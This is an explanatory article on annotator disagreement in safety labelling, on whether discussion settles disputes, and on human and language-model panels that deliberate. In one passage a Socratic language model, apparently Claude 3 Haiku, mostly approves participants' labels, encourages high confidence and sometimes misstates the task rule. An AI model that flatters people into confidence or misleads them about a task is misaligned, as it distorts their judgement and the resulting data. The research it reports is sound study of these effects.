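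Repairing the rule is therefore most worthwhile when the same question recurs. Suppose annotators disagree about 100 replies. If 60 of the disputes come from three questions, such as whether quantities matter, three new clauses can settle all 60. If the other 40 each raise a different question, settling them by rule takes 40 more clauses, most of which annotators will never need again. Longer instructions are also easier to misapply. MicroTalk's annotators made mistakes on sentences that the guidelines already covered. And each new clause may conflict with earlier labels, so the project has to recheck them.

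Defenders of repair can answer that a rule doesn't need to be complete to be useful, and that the developer can keep revising it as new cases appear. A written rule also meets part of the perspectivists' objection, since critics can read it and see who adopted it. But it does not protect the minority, because the developer can fully understand the helpline worker's explanation and still write a clause that goes against her.

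### Where these views part from argument exchange

MicroTalk and Cicero used items that had a correct label before any discussion. For unclear items, people who favour repairing the rule think a correct label may not exist until the developer creates one. Perspectivists doubt that every question needs a correct label, even when everyone understands the question the same way. All three approaches could be right about different items, because a reply may break an explicit rule, fall into a gap in the rule, or divide people who understand the rule.

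These approaches also use reasons differently. In Cicero, annotators give reasons to show a partner which label is right. In Revolt, their reasons show the developer what the instructions fail to settle. The perspectivist models of Mostafazadeh Davani's and Gordon's teams don't use reasons at all. They can predict that the helpline worker will say "unsafe", but their output doesn't include what she learned from the callers.

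Annotators can discuss their labels without having to settle their disagreements. Fazelpour and Fleisher are equally critical of isolated voting and deliberation that seeks consensus. They would have annotators justify their labels and respond to dissent, because people who expect a challenge tend to offer better evidence. They value this exchange even if it ends without agreement. A project could let annotators argue and store their first labels, their reasons and their final labels. The first labels are important because nobody can reconstruct afterwards what annotators thought before they talked.

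Authority is harder to share. In Cicero, the annotators' final labels determine the result. In Revolt and the three-stage workflow, the developer makes the final decision and can overrule all the annotators. In jury learning, authority belongs to whoever assigns the seats. Fleisig and colleagues describe a range from "democratic" labelling, in which every member of a community counts, to "expert-driven" labelling, in which only informed people do, and they ask projects to choose a position openly. They count lived experience as expertise, so the helpline worker might deserve more than one vote in three, but someone would first have to decide that her experience is relevant to the parent's question.

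## Which disagreements argument can settle

The guidelines determined the correct label for each sentence used to test MicroTalk and Cicero. Many safety labels depend instead on how someone interprets a vague term or ranks competing values, so an argument may have no firm standard to appeal to. To study such cases, researchers have let annotators discuss an item without requiring them to agree. They count a disagreement as resolved if the annotators end up choosing the same label, whether or not that label is correct.

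### Sarcasm and the "lived in" task

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, recruited 316 annotators on Mechanical Turk to discuss two kinds of text. In the objective task, annotators decided whether a sentence shows that a person lived or died in a place. The 40 sentences came from MicroTalk's dataset, and annotators had the official definition on screen. In the subjective task, they decided whether an Amazon review was sarcastic, with no formal definition of sarcasm. The researchers chose 40 short reviews on which five earlier annotators had split three to two.

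The procedure had four stages, which started an hour apart:

1. Each annotator labels ten items alone, highlights the words that support each label, and predicts whether other people will disagree and why.
2. The software forms groups of three in which one person disagrees with the other two. Each member explains their label in a group chat.
3. The group discusses the item again. Each member then privately chooses one of the two labels or "irresolvable", and says what caused the disagreement.
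4. Members see each other's final choices and explain why they did or did not agree.

A dispute counted as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same one of the two labels. The researchers included an "irresolvable" option to reduce the pressure to agree. But they also offered a bonus for each item that the whole group answered correctly, so one holdout could cost the others money.

After some annotators dropped out, 308 groups remained for analysis. All three members were still active in 206 of them. In the other 102, one of the two members who had agreed on a label had left, so the discussion was between two people with opposite labels.

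Schaekermann and colleagues do not report what share of disputes ended in agreement in each task. But among 136 groups with a lone dissenter, about half ended on the original majority's label, so at least roughly half of these disputes ended in agreement. The researchers take the even split between this outcome and all others as evidence that dissenters did not simply give in. This evidence is weak, because the other outcomes include groups that stayed divided. If 50 groups in 100 adopted the majority's label, 45 stayed divided and 5 adopted the dissenter's label, the split would be even although the majority had won ten times as often as the dissenter.

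The researchers could measure accuracy only on 25 of the "lived in" and "died in" sentences, which had known answers. In two small comparison groups, 24 annotators reconsidered their labels alone, and 26 did so after seeing who agreed and disagreed with them, but without discussion. Annotators who discussed the sentences were significantly more accurate than both comparison groups, and only they improved significantly on the labels people first gave.

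In Ho and Yin's experiments, people who worked alone had no chance to revise their answers, so the gain from discussion might have come from taking a second look. This experiment helps address that doubt, because neither a second look nor knowing how the others had voted accounted for the gain. However, the researchers left out answers that annotators had changed to "irresolvable", so anyone who gave up on a hard sentence after discussing it was not marked down. The sarcastic reviews had no known answers, so the experiment can't show whether discussion improved those labels.

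### What went with agreement

The researchers also estimated how strongly each feature of a dispute was associated with its resolution. The table shows these estimates converted to odds ratios. A value of 0.5 means that the feature was associated with half the odds of resolution, with the other features held constant.

| Feature of the dispute | Odds of resolution multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Every member says the item is a matter of personal taste, compared with none | 0.12 |
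| Every member blames an unclear definition, compared with none | 0.23 |
| Every member blames contradictory evidence in the text, compared with none | 0.23 |
| Members write equal amounts, compared with one writing almost nothing | 0.23 |
| Three people in the discussion, compared with two | 0.51 |
| Sarcasm task, compared with the objective task | 1.84 (not significant) |

Suppose a group has an 80% chance of agreeing when its members mention none of these problems. The chance falls to 48% if they all blame an unclear definition, and to 32% if they all call the item a matter of taste.

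The model uses the causes that annotators named after the discussion, so these figures may not show which disputes are worth discussing. The annotators had not yet seen each other's final choices, but they knew how the discussion had gone, and people who feel they have failed to persuade each other may well conclude that the question was subjective. The researchers also asked for likely causes before the discussion and published their data, so someone could test whether those earlier answers predict the outcome.

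Surprisingly, once the model accounts for the causes, disputes about sarcasm were no harder to resolve than disputes about where someone had lived (last row). Annotators in the sarcasm task blamed unclear definitions more often (43%, compared with 28%), but some disputes about reviews ended as soon as a person reread the text and noticed that the praise was a joke. Calling a whole task "subjective" is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular dispute in it can be settled.

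Discussions with unequal participation were also more likely to end in agreement, and in agreement on the right label. Perhaps one person had noticed something and did most of the explaining. Or people who conceded early may have stopped writing, so that the agreement caused the imbalance. The effect of group size may have an even simpler explanation, since three people have to agree instead of two.

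Among resolved disputes with a known answer, groups that blamed their disagreement on missing context were more likely to end on the right label. This makes sense for the "lived in" task, whose guidelines tell annotators not to assume anything the sentence leaves out. Once someone pointed out that a partner had imagined a missing detail, the group could apply that rule to find the answer. Groups that thought they needed more expertise were more likely to agree on the wrong label. Both estimates are very imprecise.

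Annotators' predictions of whether other people would disagree were right 61% of the time in the objective task (where guessing would score 50%) and no better than chance in the sarcasm task. A project therefore can't rely on annotators to pick out in advance the subjective items that need discussion.

### Experts reading sleep recordings

One might expect experts with detailed guidelines to settle more disagreements. Sleep technologists divide a night's recording of brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity into 30-second windows and label each as wakefulness, rapid eye movement (REM) sleep or one of three other sleep stages. The task involves no moral values, but it requires interpretation, and nobody can look up the true stage.

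In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues had three certified technologists label 1,920 windows separately and then discuss 30 of the disputed ones face to face. The technologists could declare a window irresolvable, but all 30 discussions ended unanimously. The agreed labels often differed from a majority vote (Cohen's kappa 0.54). One technologist's original labels matched the agreed ones no better than chance. The others may have corrected her mistakes or just overruled her, and there is no way to tell which without a known answer.

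In the transcripts, one common reason for disagreement was that the technologists had set their screens to different scales, so the same wave looked larger to one than to another. Another was that a window contained parts of two stages and they disputed which was dominant. In three cases, a label depended on how many times someone had gone through the whole recording. In three cases, including one of these, the dispute disappeared once the technologists had settled an earlier window.

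Two people looking at the same screen can easily resolve a difference in scale. A disagreement over a window that contains two sleep stages is harder to resolve. Schaekermann and colleagues suggest that the brain may take minutes to move between stages, and that different parts of it can be in different states at once. If so, the technologists could agree on a label for the window even though it has no single correct stage. Annotators could similarly agree on where "material" help begins by choosing a line rather than finding an existing one.

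A larger project produced less agreement. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) assigned 36 technologists to 12 panels of three and gave each panel one overnight recording. Members of the same panel disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 windows (44%). They then took turns online, each reviewing every disputed window once. For each window, they read any reasons already given, chose a label again and cited at least one of 36 rules to support it. The paper calls this adjudication, although nobody on a panel could overrule the others. After all three members had taken their turns, 1,667 disputes (37%) were still unresolved.

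The procedure probably explains much of the difference between 30 out of 30 and 63%. In the online version, the first reviewer could not reply to the third, so another round might have settled more disputes. The people who met face to face could talk for as long as they liked, but they were also under more social pressure. During the in-person sessions that preceded the online system, the researchers noticed that the most dominant people and those who seemed most expert could sway the discussion, so they hid everyone's identity online.

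Panels whose members had different levels of experience disagreed more often and had more trouble settling their disputes. Different screen scales made disagreement more likely at first but had no significant effect on whether it lasted, which fits the idea that such disputes are easy to clear up. When only some members had switched on a frequency filter, which also changes how the signal looks, disagreement was more likely at first and the odds that it would last were more than twice as high. Panels were no more likely to disagree at first about windows in which the signal changed over time, but when they did disagree, the odds that the dispute would remain unresolved were about 70% higher.

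The strongest predictor was which features of the recording people cited. If some members of a panel mentioned slow brain waves and others did not, the odds that the dispute would persist were more than 100 times higher. This is partly circular, because technologists who end up choosing different stages have to cite different rules, and different rules involve different features. But when only some members mentioned a major body movement, the panel was more likely to reach agreement, perhaps because a body movement is easy to see once someone points it out.

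Expert discussions can also help people who did not take part in them. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020) describes an experiment with ten non-specialist eye care professionals. Those who read specialists' discussions of difficult cases understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis better than those who only learned which of their own labels were wrong. Schaekermann (2020), in *Human-AI Interaction in the Presence of Ambiguity*, reports that reading such discussions also improved generalists' accuracy on difficult cases.

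### Choosing between more context and a discussion

Annotators may disagree because they lack information or because they apply different standards, and a project could save money by telling the two apart before it pays for discussions. Quanze Chen and Amy Zhang designed *Judgment Sieve* to do this. Each annotator marks the range of ratings they would accept instead of giving a single rating. A wide range means that the annotator is unsure, and ranges in different places mean that annotators disagree.

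The ambiguity score is the average width of the ranges. The disagreement score depends on how much they overlap. Wide ranges overlap more often by chance, so the calculation subtracts the overlap that chance would produce. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is roughly the width of the other person's range:

agreement of annotator i = sum over every other annotator j of (share of i's range that overlaps with j's − width of j's range)

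disagreement score = −(average agreement across annotators)

Suppose two annotators rate how harmful the reply about household cleaners is:

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both unsure | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Both sure, but opposed | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

An item whose ambiguity score is above a threshold gets more context. An item below that threshold goes to discussion if its disagreement score is high. The ambiguity check comes first because people may not be able to settle a dispute while they are still guessing at the facts.

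Chen and Zhang tested the two remedies by having annotators rate 50 pairs of words for similarity and 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages for toxicity. To simulate a search for context, the researchers first withheld and then restored a sentence using each word, or the comment that each Wikipedia comment was answering. For the other remedy, small groups discussed items and wrote guidelines. After removing duplicates, the researchers had six guidelines for word similarity and five for toxicity. New annotators then rated the items with these guidelines in their instructions.

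| | Word similarity | Comment toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Change in ambiguity with added context, most ambiguous tenth of items | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Change in disagreement with new guidelines, most disputed tenth of items | −22.2% | −11.2% |

All four reductions were statistically significant, but a tenth of 50 items is only five. The researchers also picked these items for their extreme scores, which tend to fall when new people rate the same items, even without a remedy. The other remedy provides a partial check, since this effect would lower scores under it too. Context did not significantly reduce disagreement about the most disputed items, and guidelines did not significantly reduce ambiguity in the most ambiguous ones. But the direct comparisons between the two remedies were not significant either.

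The guidelines had no significant effect when applied to all 50 items, and both average scores rose slightly. For word similarity, the guidelines made the most disputed items significantly more ambiguous. Chen and Zhang suggest that the guidelines drew annotators' attention to considerations they had previously ignored. In a simulation that applied each remedy only to the items that needed it, both averages fell, but not significantly.

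### What the toxicity figure means for normative labels

Rating toxicity is closer to safety labelling than any other task in these experiments. The fall of 11.2% suggests that people can turn a normative dispute into guidance that brings later annotators somewhat closer together. The fall was half as large as the one for word similarity. Chen and Zhang think disputes about toxicity may be harder to resolve, but five items per task are too few to be confident of that.

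The people who argued did not produce the final ratings, so the figure measures the effect of the guidelines, not whether anyone was persuaded. It is therefore better evidence for using discussion to fix guidelines than for using it to change annotators' minds. Some guidelines also worked better as rules than others. Under one guideline, statements about policies rather than people don't count as toxic, which settles a recognisable class of comments. Under another, condescending statements are likely to be toxic, but annotators can still disagree about what is condescending.

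The 11.2% figure is a change in a disagreement score, not the share of disputes that ended. Zero on this score is the agreement expected by chance, and the score can miss the kind of dispute that matters most for safety. Suppose three annotators give a reply a range of 0.1 to 0.2 and two give it 0.8 to 0.9. Annotators within each camp agree completely, so the disagreement score is −1.2, which counts as more agreement than chance. Five annotators whose equally narrow ranges are scattered along the scale would score 0.4. The most disputed tenth may therefore leave out items that divide people into two firm camps, as a conflict of values might.

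Adding context can also reveal a conflict of values. When annotators saw the comment being answered, ambiguity fell but average disagreement about toxicity rose by 3.54%. The rise was not significant by the researchers' standard, but they suggest that annotators who understood the setting may have discovered that they meant different things by "toxic". In the household cleaners example, annotators who learn that a parent asked the question may find they still disagree about how much weight to give a possible poisoner.

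*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examines a similar distinction in AI systems' answers to health questions. When information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, the odds that physicians would disagree about an answer were 2.55 times as high. Real medical uncertainty did not change these odds. But missing information and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying more context would probably leave most of it unresolved.

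### Recording that nobody agreed

A project that allows discussion also has to decide what to record when it fails. Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, labelled 1,954 short audio clips in English and Spanish for toxicity, with three annotators for each language. They worked in three stages:

1. Each annotator labels the clip "yes", "no" or "cannot say".
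2. Each annotator reviews the majority label alone and flags it if they object. Clips on which all three gave different answers go to the next stage automatically.
3. The annotators discuss these clips together, starting with the reasons of the person who objected. If they still can't agree, they record "No consensus".

The annotators initially agreed on 66% of the clips, and only 7% went to a discussion. On roughly a quarter of the clips, someone had dissented but nobody asked to reopen the question after seeing the majority label. Some of these dissenters had presumably made a slip or had only a weak preference, and others may have deferred to their colleagues. The final label was "Cannot say" for 40 clips and "No consensus" for 8.

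"Cannot say" means that the annotators agree the clip does not contain enough information, for example because an insult might have been a joke between friends. A longer recording might help. "No consensus" means that the annotators heard each other's reasons and still wanted different labels, so the project may need to ask whoever wrote the definition of toxicity. One of the unresolved clips was a Spanish sentence about killing an opponent and making his people servants, which sounds like a passage read aloud. More context could reveal whether the speaker was quoting, but someone would still have to decide whether a quoted threat is toxic.

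A majority vote would have turned many of these clips into an ordinary "yes" or "no". The "irresolvable" option in the sarcasm experiment was better, but it did not distinguish a lack of information from a conflict of standards. *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations* (2025) proposes an ambiguity measure that includes an explicit "can't solve" answer. Projects can use this measure to rank or filter items.

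Bell and colleagues kept the uncertain clips, so they could also test how toxicity classifiers treat them. Two of the four classifiers never flagged an uncertain clip, and the other two flagged some. The researchers counted every flag as a false alarm, but a developer more worried about missing something dangerous could reasonably count it as caution.

The small number of "No consensus" labels may not be typical, because the annotators were the researchers, who met often and refined their guidelines together as they went. Crowdworkers who had never met would probably leave more disagreements unresolved.

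### Disputes that yield, and disputes that may not

The share of disputes that end in agreement does not depend in any simple way on how value-laden the subject is:

| Discussion | Disputes | Ended in a shared label |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep stages, face to face | 30 | 100% |
| Sleep stages, online in turns | 4,543 | 63% |
| Toxicity of speech, among colleagues | about 137 | about 94%, including "Cannot say" |

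The colleagues agreed about toxicity more often than the online panels agreed about sleep. The cause of a dispute seems a better guide than its subject to whether argument can settle it, although the evidence is much stronger for some causes than for others.

The best evidence that argument can settle a disagreement comes from cases where an annotator has overlooked something a colleague can point to, such as a rule or a phrase in the item. Discussion improved accuracy on the "lived in" sentences in several experiments, and reconsidering without discussion did not help in the one experiment that tested it. Differences in screen scale may also be easy to clear up, but the evidence for this comes only from sleep recordings, where disputes were harder to settle if people had used different filters.

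Annotators can discover by arguing that they are missing a fact, but they can't get the fact that way, so someone would still have to check what is written on the bottles of cleaner. They can settle the disagreement without the fact if they have a rule for what to do when information is missing, as they did in the "lived in" guidelines.

If a rule is unclear, annotators may agree on an interpretation, but another group could agree on a different one. The sarcasm experiment suggests that disputes over unclear rules are harder to resolve. Judgment Sieve suggests that discussing them can still produce useful guidelines, but its results come from a few items.

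The evidence is thinnest for conflicts of values. Bench-Capon's value-based framework shows how people could accept the same arguments and still reach different verdicts, but it does not predict how often they would refuse to change their minds. In the sarcasm experiment, annotators who called an item subjective meant that the answer depended on personal preferences and taste, which differ from moral convictions. The toxicity experiments did not establish which disputes came from values and which from carelessness or different readings. To find out how often argument resolves conflicts of values, researchers would have to identify the cause of each dispute before the discussion and then compare how often each kind was resolved, which none of these experiments did.

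## Whether the better argument wins

When annotators agree on a label after arguing, they may have found the one that the rule and the item best support, or one side may have given in to someone more confident, more senior or more stubborn. The dataset looks the same either way. The former helpline worker might persuade her four colleagues because she knows something about poisonings that they don't, or they might wear her down because they outnumber her.

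### What agreement after a discussion is worth

Luo, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection*, collected sentences from reviews of scientific papers. A sentence counted as toxic if, for example, it attacked the authors personally or made a criticism too vague to act on. Three senior researchers labelled 50 sentences independently, discussed those they disagreed on, and could then change their labels. The two who agreed most labelled 300 more in the same way. Their Cohen's kappa on the 300 was 0.60 before discussion and 0.92 afterwards.

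An invented example shows how little such a rise reveals about correctness. Two annotators label 100 replies, and each calls half of them safe. They agree on 80, which gives a kappa of 0.60. They then discuss the other 20 and settle 16, so they agree on 96, and kappa rises to 0.92 if each still calls half the replies safe. Suppose the developer has a correct label for every reply, and both annotators were right about 70 of the 80 replies they initially agreed on. One of them was right in each of the 20 disputes, so their average accuracy before the discussion was 80%.

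| Who prevails in the 16 settled disputes | Kappa afterwards | Average accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Always the annotator with the right label | 0.92 | 88% |
| Each side half the time | 0.92 | 80% |
| Always the annotator with the wrong label | 0.92 | 72% |

The discussion can't help with the ten replies on which both annotators made the same mistake, because their labels match and they see nothing to discuss.

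Luo's team had no separate gold label, so nobody can tell which row their discussions resemble. The final dataset also excludes every sentence on which the annotators still disagreed, 23 of the 300 and 14 of the first 50. Excluding them makes the test set cleaner, but it also makes toxicity in peer review look more clear-cut than the annotators found it.

The annotators did exchange real reasons. In one dispute, they considered whether the word "just" in a reviewer's question belittled the authors. They agreed to treat such a word as assertive, not toxic, if it is not on the guidelines' list of emotive language and deleting it would weaken the criticism. Other readers of peer reviews might draw the line elsewhere, but both annotators could apply this test again.

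It is doubtful that they did so consistently. In the first round, the highest kappa between any two annotators was 0.74 before the discussion and 0.83 after it. When the chosen pair labelled new sentences alone, their kappa was 0.60. The new sentences may have been harder, and a pair chosen for its high score would probably score lower next time. Still, much of the agreement from the first discussion did not carry over.

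In *Annotator in the Loop*, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) hired a small team through a staffing agency to label nearly 12,000 online comments for qualities such as curiosity and moral outrage. The annotators helped refine the definitions during training, then met weekly to discuss difficult examples. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was on average 0.248 higher than in a dataset of similar size that crowdworkers labelled from a template without feedback.

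Discussion may account for only part of this difference. The researchers also interviewed candidates, gave them several hours of training and revised the definitions. In two earlier pilots with crowdworkers, agreement rose for almost every quality after the researchers refined only the definitions. Pay may also have encouraged people to conform, since one group earned a higher hourly rate for working fast with good agreement scores. An annotator can improve her score by learning what her colleagues usually choose, whether or not she thinks they are right.

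The team could also have shared a political slant. In a survey at the end, no annotator identified as centrist or right of centre. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues acknowledge that alpha measures how closely an annotator agrees with the others, not how good the labels are.

### Majorities, status and confidence

Conformity is hard to identify because giving in is often reasonable. Suppose three annotators, each independently right 60% of the time, split two to one. In such splits, the majority is right 60% of the time and the dissenter 40%. A dissenter with no further evidence should therefore lean towards the majority.

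The same figures give a rough test for excessive conformity. If the majority's label stands after discussion in 90 of 100 such disputes, the dissenters prevailed in at most ten. They were right in 40, so at least 30 correct dissenters lost the argument. If each annotator is instead right 80% of the time, the dissenter is right in only 20 of the 100 disputes, and at least ten correct dissenters lost.

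To apply this test, a project has to record how often dissenters were right and how often they prevailed. Schaekermann's experiment with sarcastic reviews and "lived in" sentences nearly provides this record, but its figures don't separate groups that followed the dissenter from groups that stayed divided.

There is even less evidence on the influence of status in annotation groups. Schaekermann's team hid the sleep technologists' identities online to reduce this influence, but did not measure how many labels it had changed, or in which direction. Deferring to a senior colleague can also be sensible, since experience is some evidence of accuracy. But if annotators defer without examining her reasons, the project could have skipped the discussion and given her label more weight.

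Confidence is no better a guide to accuracy, since Lorenz's students became more confident without becoming significantly more accurate as a group. Annotators can also be misled without meeting each other, as happened in early versions of MicroTalk when annotators switched to wrong answers.

### How to separate learning from conformity

A project could distinguish the two with an experiment in four steps:

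1. Annotators label every item alone and say how sure they are, so that the researchers know who later moved towards whom.
2. Someone outside the discussion settles a gold label for each item beforehand, and nobody in the discussion sees it.
3. At random, some annotators discuss their disagreements, some see only the other labels, and some reconsider alone.
4. Everyone labels new items alone a few days later. The new items raise the same questions in different words.

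The gold label shows whether annotators changed their labels in the right direction. The comparison groups show how much of the change came from taking a second look or knowing the vote tally. The new items show whether annotators can apply what they learned from the discussion. An annotator who switched to "safe" because a colleague pointed out the exception for ordinary warnings should apply that exception to a new reply about bleach and vinegar. One who switched only to end the conversation will probably go back to "unsafe".

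However, a poor result on new items does not prove conformity, because some good arguments concern a fact that matters for only one item, such as what is printed on a particular bottle. The researchers would need to sort the disputes by cause before concluding that the annotators had conformed.

Researchers could isolate the effect of status by showing annotators the same written argument and attributing it at random to a newcomer or a senior reviewer. If the argument changes more labels when it is attributed to the senior reviewer, the difference comes from the author's supposed status. They could test the effect of confidence in the same way, by adding "I'm certain" to some copies.

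Few experiments have included more than two of the four steps. Schaekermann's team included the first three for some "lived in" sentences, and discussion improved accuracy on those. But Cicero's annotators were not significantly better on four new sentences, and Ho and Yin found that discussion alone did not improve later work. So arguing can apparently lead annotators to the right label for an item without making them much better at the task.

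When annotators disagree about values, there may be no gold label to hold out. Researchers can still ask each annotator privately, some days later, whether she stands by the agreed label. This would reveal who had only gone along with it, but not whether the others had been persuaded of something true.

### A model that asks questions

A language model has no seniority, and annotators don't have to wait for it to be available. Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, therefore replaced the human discussion partner with a model that asks Socratic questions. They used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic has since superseded, and the same sarcastic reviews and "lived in" or "died in" sentences as Schaekermann's experiment.

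Each of the 133 participants handled one review and one sentence, in three stages:

1. They labelled both items alone and rated their confidence.
2. They discussed each label with the model and had to reply at least twice. The prompt told the model to ask for evidence, probe the reasoning and point out inconsistencies, while staying impartial and using no outside knowledge.
3. They labelled both items again, this time with the extra option "not sure".

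The researchers compared the results with the published data from the live discussions of 2018:

| | Socratic model | Live discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm labels changed | 6.15% | 11.44% |
| "Lived in" and "died in" labels changed | 23.85% | 7.63% |
| Accuracy on sentences with known answers | 53.5% before, 64.8% after | 47.2% before, 48.9% after |
| Labels given with high confidence | 57.5% before, 85.3% after | 65.7% before, 66.4% after |

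The difference for sarcasm was not significant. The other results appear to favour the model, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two methods, and the participants came from different platforms in different years. The live-discussion figures also include labels that nobody discussed because there was too little disagreement, which makes discussion look less effective than it was. This may be why the gain here is under two percentage points, whereas the original analysis found a significant improvement among people who discussed the sentences.

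The accuracy figure for the Socratic model rests on only 71 labels, of which 38 were right before the conversation and 46 after it. The changes ran almost entirely in one direction:

| Correct answer | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence expresses the relation (26 labels) | 18 | 17 |
| The sentence does not express it (45 labels) | 20 | 29 |

Someone who answered "not expressed" every time would have got 45 of the 71 right, one fewer than the participants got with the model's help. As with the MicroTalk sentences, anything that pushed people towards the more common answer would have raised accuracy.

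Khadar and colleagues found such a push in the conversations. The model occasionally told participants that a sentence must state the relation explicitly, when the task also allowed a sentence to imply it. Some participants changed their labels as a result, and one thanked the model for the clarification. The researchers describe this mistake as rare and say that the model more often corrected misunderstandings of the task. But without a comparison set of mostly true sentences, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from better reasoning and how much from greater strictness.

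High-confidence labels rose by about 28 percentage points, although few of the sarcasm labels changed and there was no way to check whether those were right. This rise does not show that people reasoned better. The model's most common type of message approved the participant's label, and in at least one case it encouraged the participant to record the label with high confidence. Participants could have moved on after two replies, but many continued until the model approved. A project that gives more weight to confident labels would therefore let the model's encouragement affect how much a label counts.

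Some exchanges look more like suggestion than argument. One participant described a review as straightforward, then picked out a passage in response to the model's question about whether any part could be read as sarcastic, and the label changed. The question may have helped the participant notice a joke they had missed. But almost any complaint contains a phrase that someone could read as sarcastic if asked to look for one.

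Participants disagreed about how easily the model could be persuaded. One found it so insistent that it would never accept his or her inference, while others thought it would agree with anyone who pressed hard enough. Khadar and colleagues argue that people can be blunter with a model than with a colleague, which removes some of the social pressure found in groups. But people can ignore a model more easily, and it may not raise the unusual experiences that a human partner would bring. In the household cleaners example, the model could ask the majority whether anyone might misuse the list, but it couldn't draw on experience of taking calls from people who had been poisoned.

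### Models that discuss labels with each other

Developers also use panels of language models as annotators, and some let the models read and respond to each other's reasons. These panels can help test whether the better argument wins. If the best-supported label always prevailed, a panel should do at least as well as its best member.

In an early experiment, the better argument did not win. *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested three leading models of the time on six labelling tasks from finance, medicine and law, using human experts' labels as the standard. When the models disagreed, each read the others' labels and reasoning and then labelled the item again, for up to two rounds. The groups did slightly better than the average single model but worse than the best one.

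Discussion raised accuracy on most of the datasets but sometimes lowered it on one set of medical notes. Tseng and colleagues also noticed that one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, tended to adopt the other models' views when its own label had been correct. All three models are now out of date, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about current systems, but any new panel is worth testing for this tendency.

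Newer models show small gains from discussion, provided that they differ from each other. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025), groups of three models forecast the answers to 202 yes-or-no questions about world events. Each model then read the others' forecasts and reasons and revised its own forecast. For groups of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5 with the same background information, log loss, an error measure that penalises confident mistakes heavily, fell from 0.501 to 0.481, or about 4%.

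Groups of three copies of one model did not improve, although they also had a second look and read three sets of reasons. The gain in mixed groups therefore probably came from differences between the models. The evidence is modest, though, because only this arrangement, out of four tested, produced a statistically significant gain (p = 0.017, uncorrected for multiple tests). When each model in a mixed group held different information, the average gain was similar, but the results varied too much to be conclusive.

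*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) reports more consistent benefits. The experiment follows a similar pattern to the one with crowds in Buenos Aires, which Navajas also led. Three small models from different companies worked on four tasks: counting disks in photographs of a jar, judging whether a conference had accepted a paper, spotting sabotage in records of an AI agent's work, and forecasting football results. The models first answered alone, then exchanged very short messages for up to ten rounds to seek a consensus. In three of the tasks, they then answered alone again.

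In all four tasks, the groups' agreed answers were more accurate than the average of the same models' initial answers. On the jar photographs, discussion reduced the error by about 16%. Letting the models see each other's numbers without talking also helped, but less than discussion did, so the messages seem to have added something beyond the numbers.

As in Schneider and Schramm's experiment, copies of the same model gained nothing by talking to each other. In three of the four tasks, the average of one model's independent answers was more accurate than the mixed group's consensus. The other models evidently moved the group away from its best member's answer more often than that member persuaded them.

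Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues answer that nobody could have known in advance which model to trust, because the best one changed from task to task. This is a fair defence of discussion in forecasting, where the outcomes are only known later. A labelling project can often identify the best model beforehand by testing each one on a few hundred items with gold labels. If one model is clearly better, the project may not need the discussion.

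After the discussion, the models' private answers also followed the consensus more closely in some tasks than in others. On the jar photographs, these answers were more accurate than the consensus, so the models had not just repeated it. In the sabotage task, 417 of 447 later ratings matched the group's number exactly. The ratings had become more accurate on average, but a developer could not treat them as independent confirmation of the consensus.

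The results of the three experiments are more alike than their headlines suggest. Each showed some benefit from argument over averaging or voting, and none showed that a group reliably matched its best member. The size of the benefit varied with the task and the models. All the tasks had a checkable answer, though for the conference papers it was only the reviewers' verdict.

### Contested questions

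Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, argues that results of this kind do not carry over to questions of value. On a contested question, discussion is supposed to help people connect their conclusions to the considerations they accept, and they need not end up agreeing. Researchers can measure this with the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI). Before and after a discussion, participants rate a list of considerations and rank a list of policies. For each pair of participants, let r_c be the correlation between their ratings and r_p the correlation between their rankings. Then

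DRI = 1 − 2 × (average of |r_c − r_p| over all pairs).

Suppose two people judge the considerations about household chemicals similarly (r_c = 0.8) but rank the policies differently (r_p = 0.3). Their DRI is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. If discussion brings their rankings closer, so that r_p = 0.7, their DRI rises to 0.8. Two people who disagree equally about both, with r_c and r_p at −0.6, score 1, the maximum. The index can therefore be as high for consistent disagreement as for consistent agreement. This makes it useful when no gold label exists, but it does not show whether anyone's position is right.

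Flechtner draws on the benchmark *Can LLMs deliberate?*, in which groups of five models worked through topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed. A third of the 1,980 runs had no discussion and served as a baseline. An automated tool rated the quality of the models' discussions at 2.94 out of 4, almost the same as the 2.98 for a human comparison group. The models gave reasons, responded to each other and stayed polite.

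With detailed instructions on how to deliberate, their DRI rose by only 0.029, compared with 0.099 in the citizens' assemblies, and the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The largest gain came on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. DRI fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala, Sweden.

The models also began with much more similar views than the citizens did. On a measure of the distance between participants' answers, model groups averaged about 6.5 and human groups 18.8. Groups that mixed models from different companies started at about 9.5, about half the human figure. Discussion brought the citizens closer together and moved the models slightly further apart.

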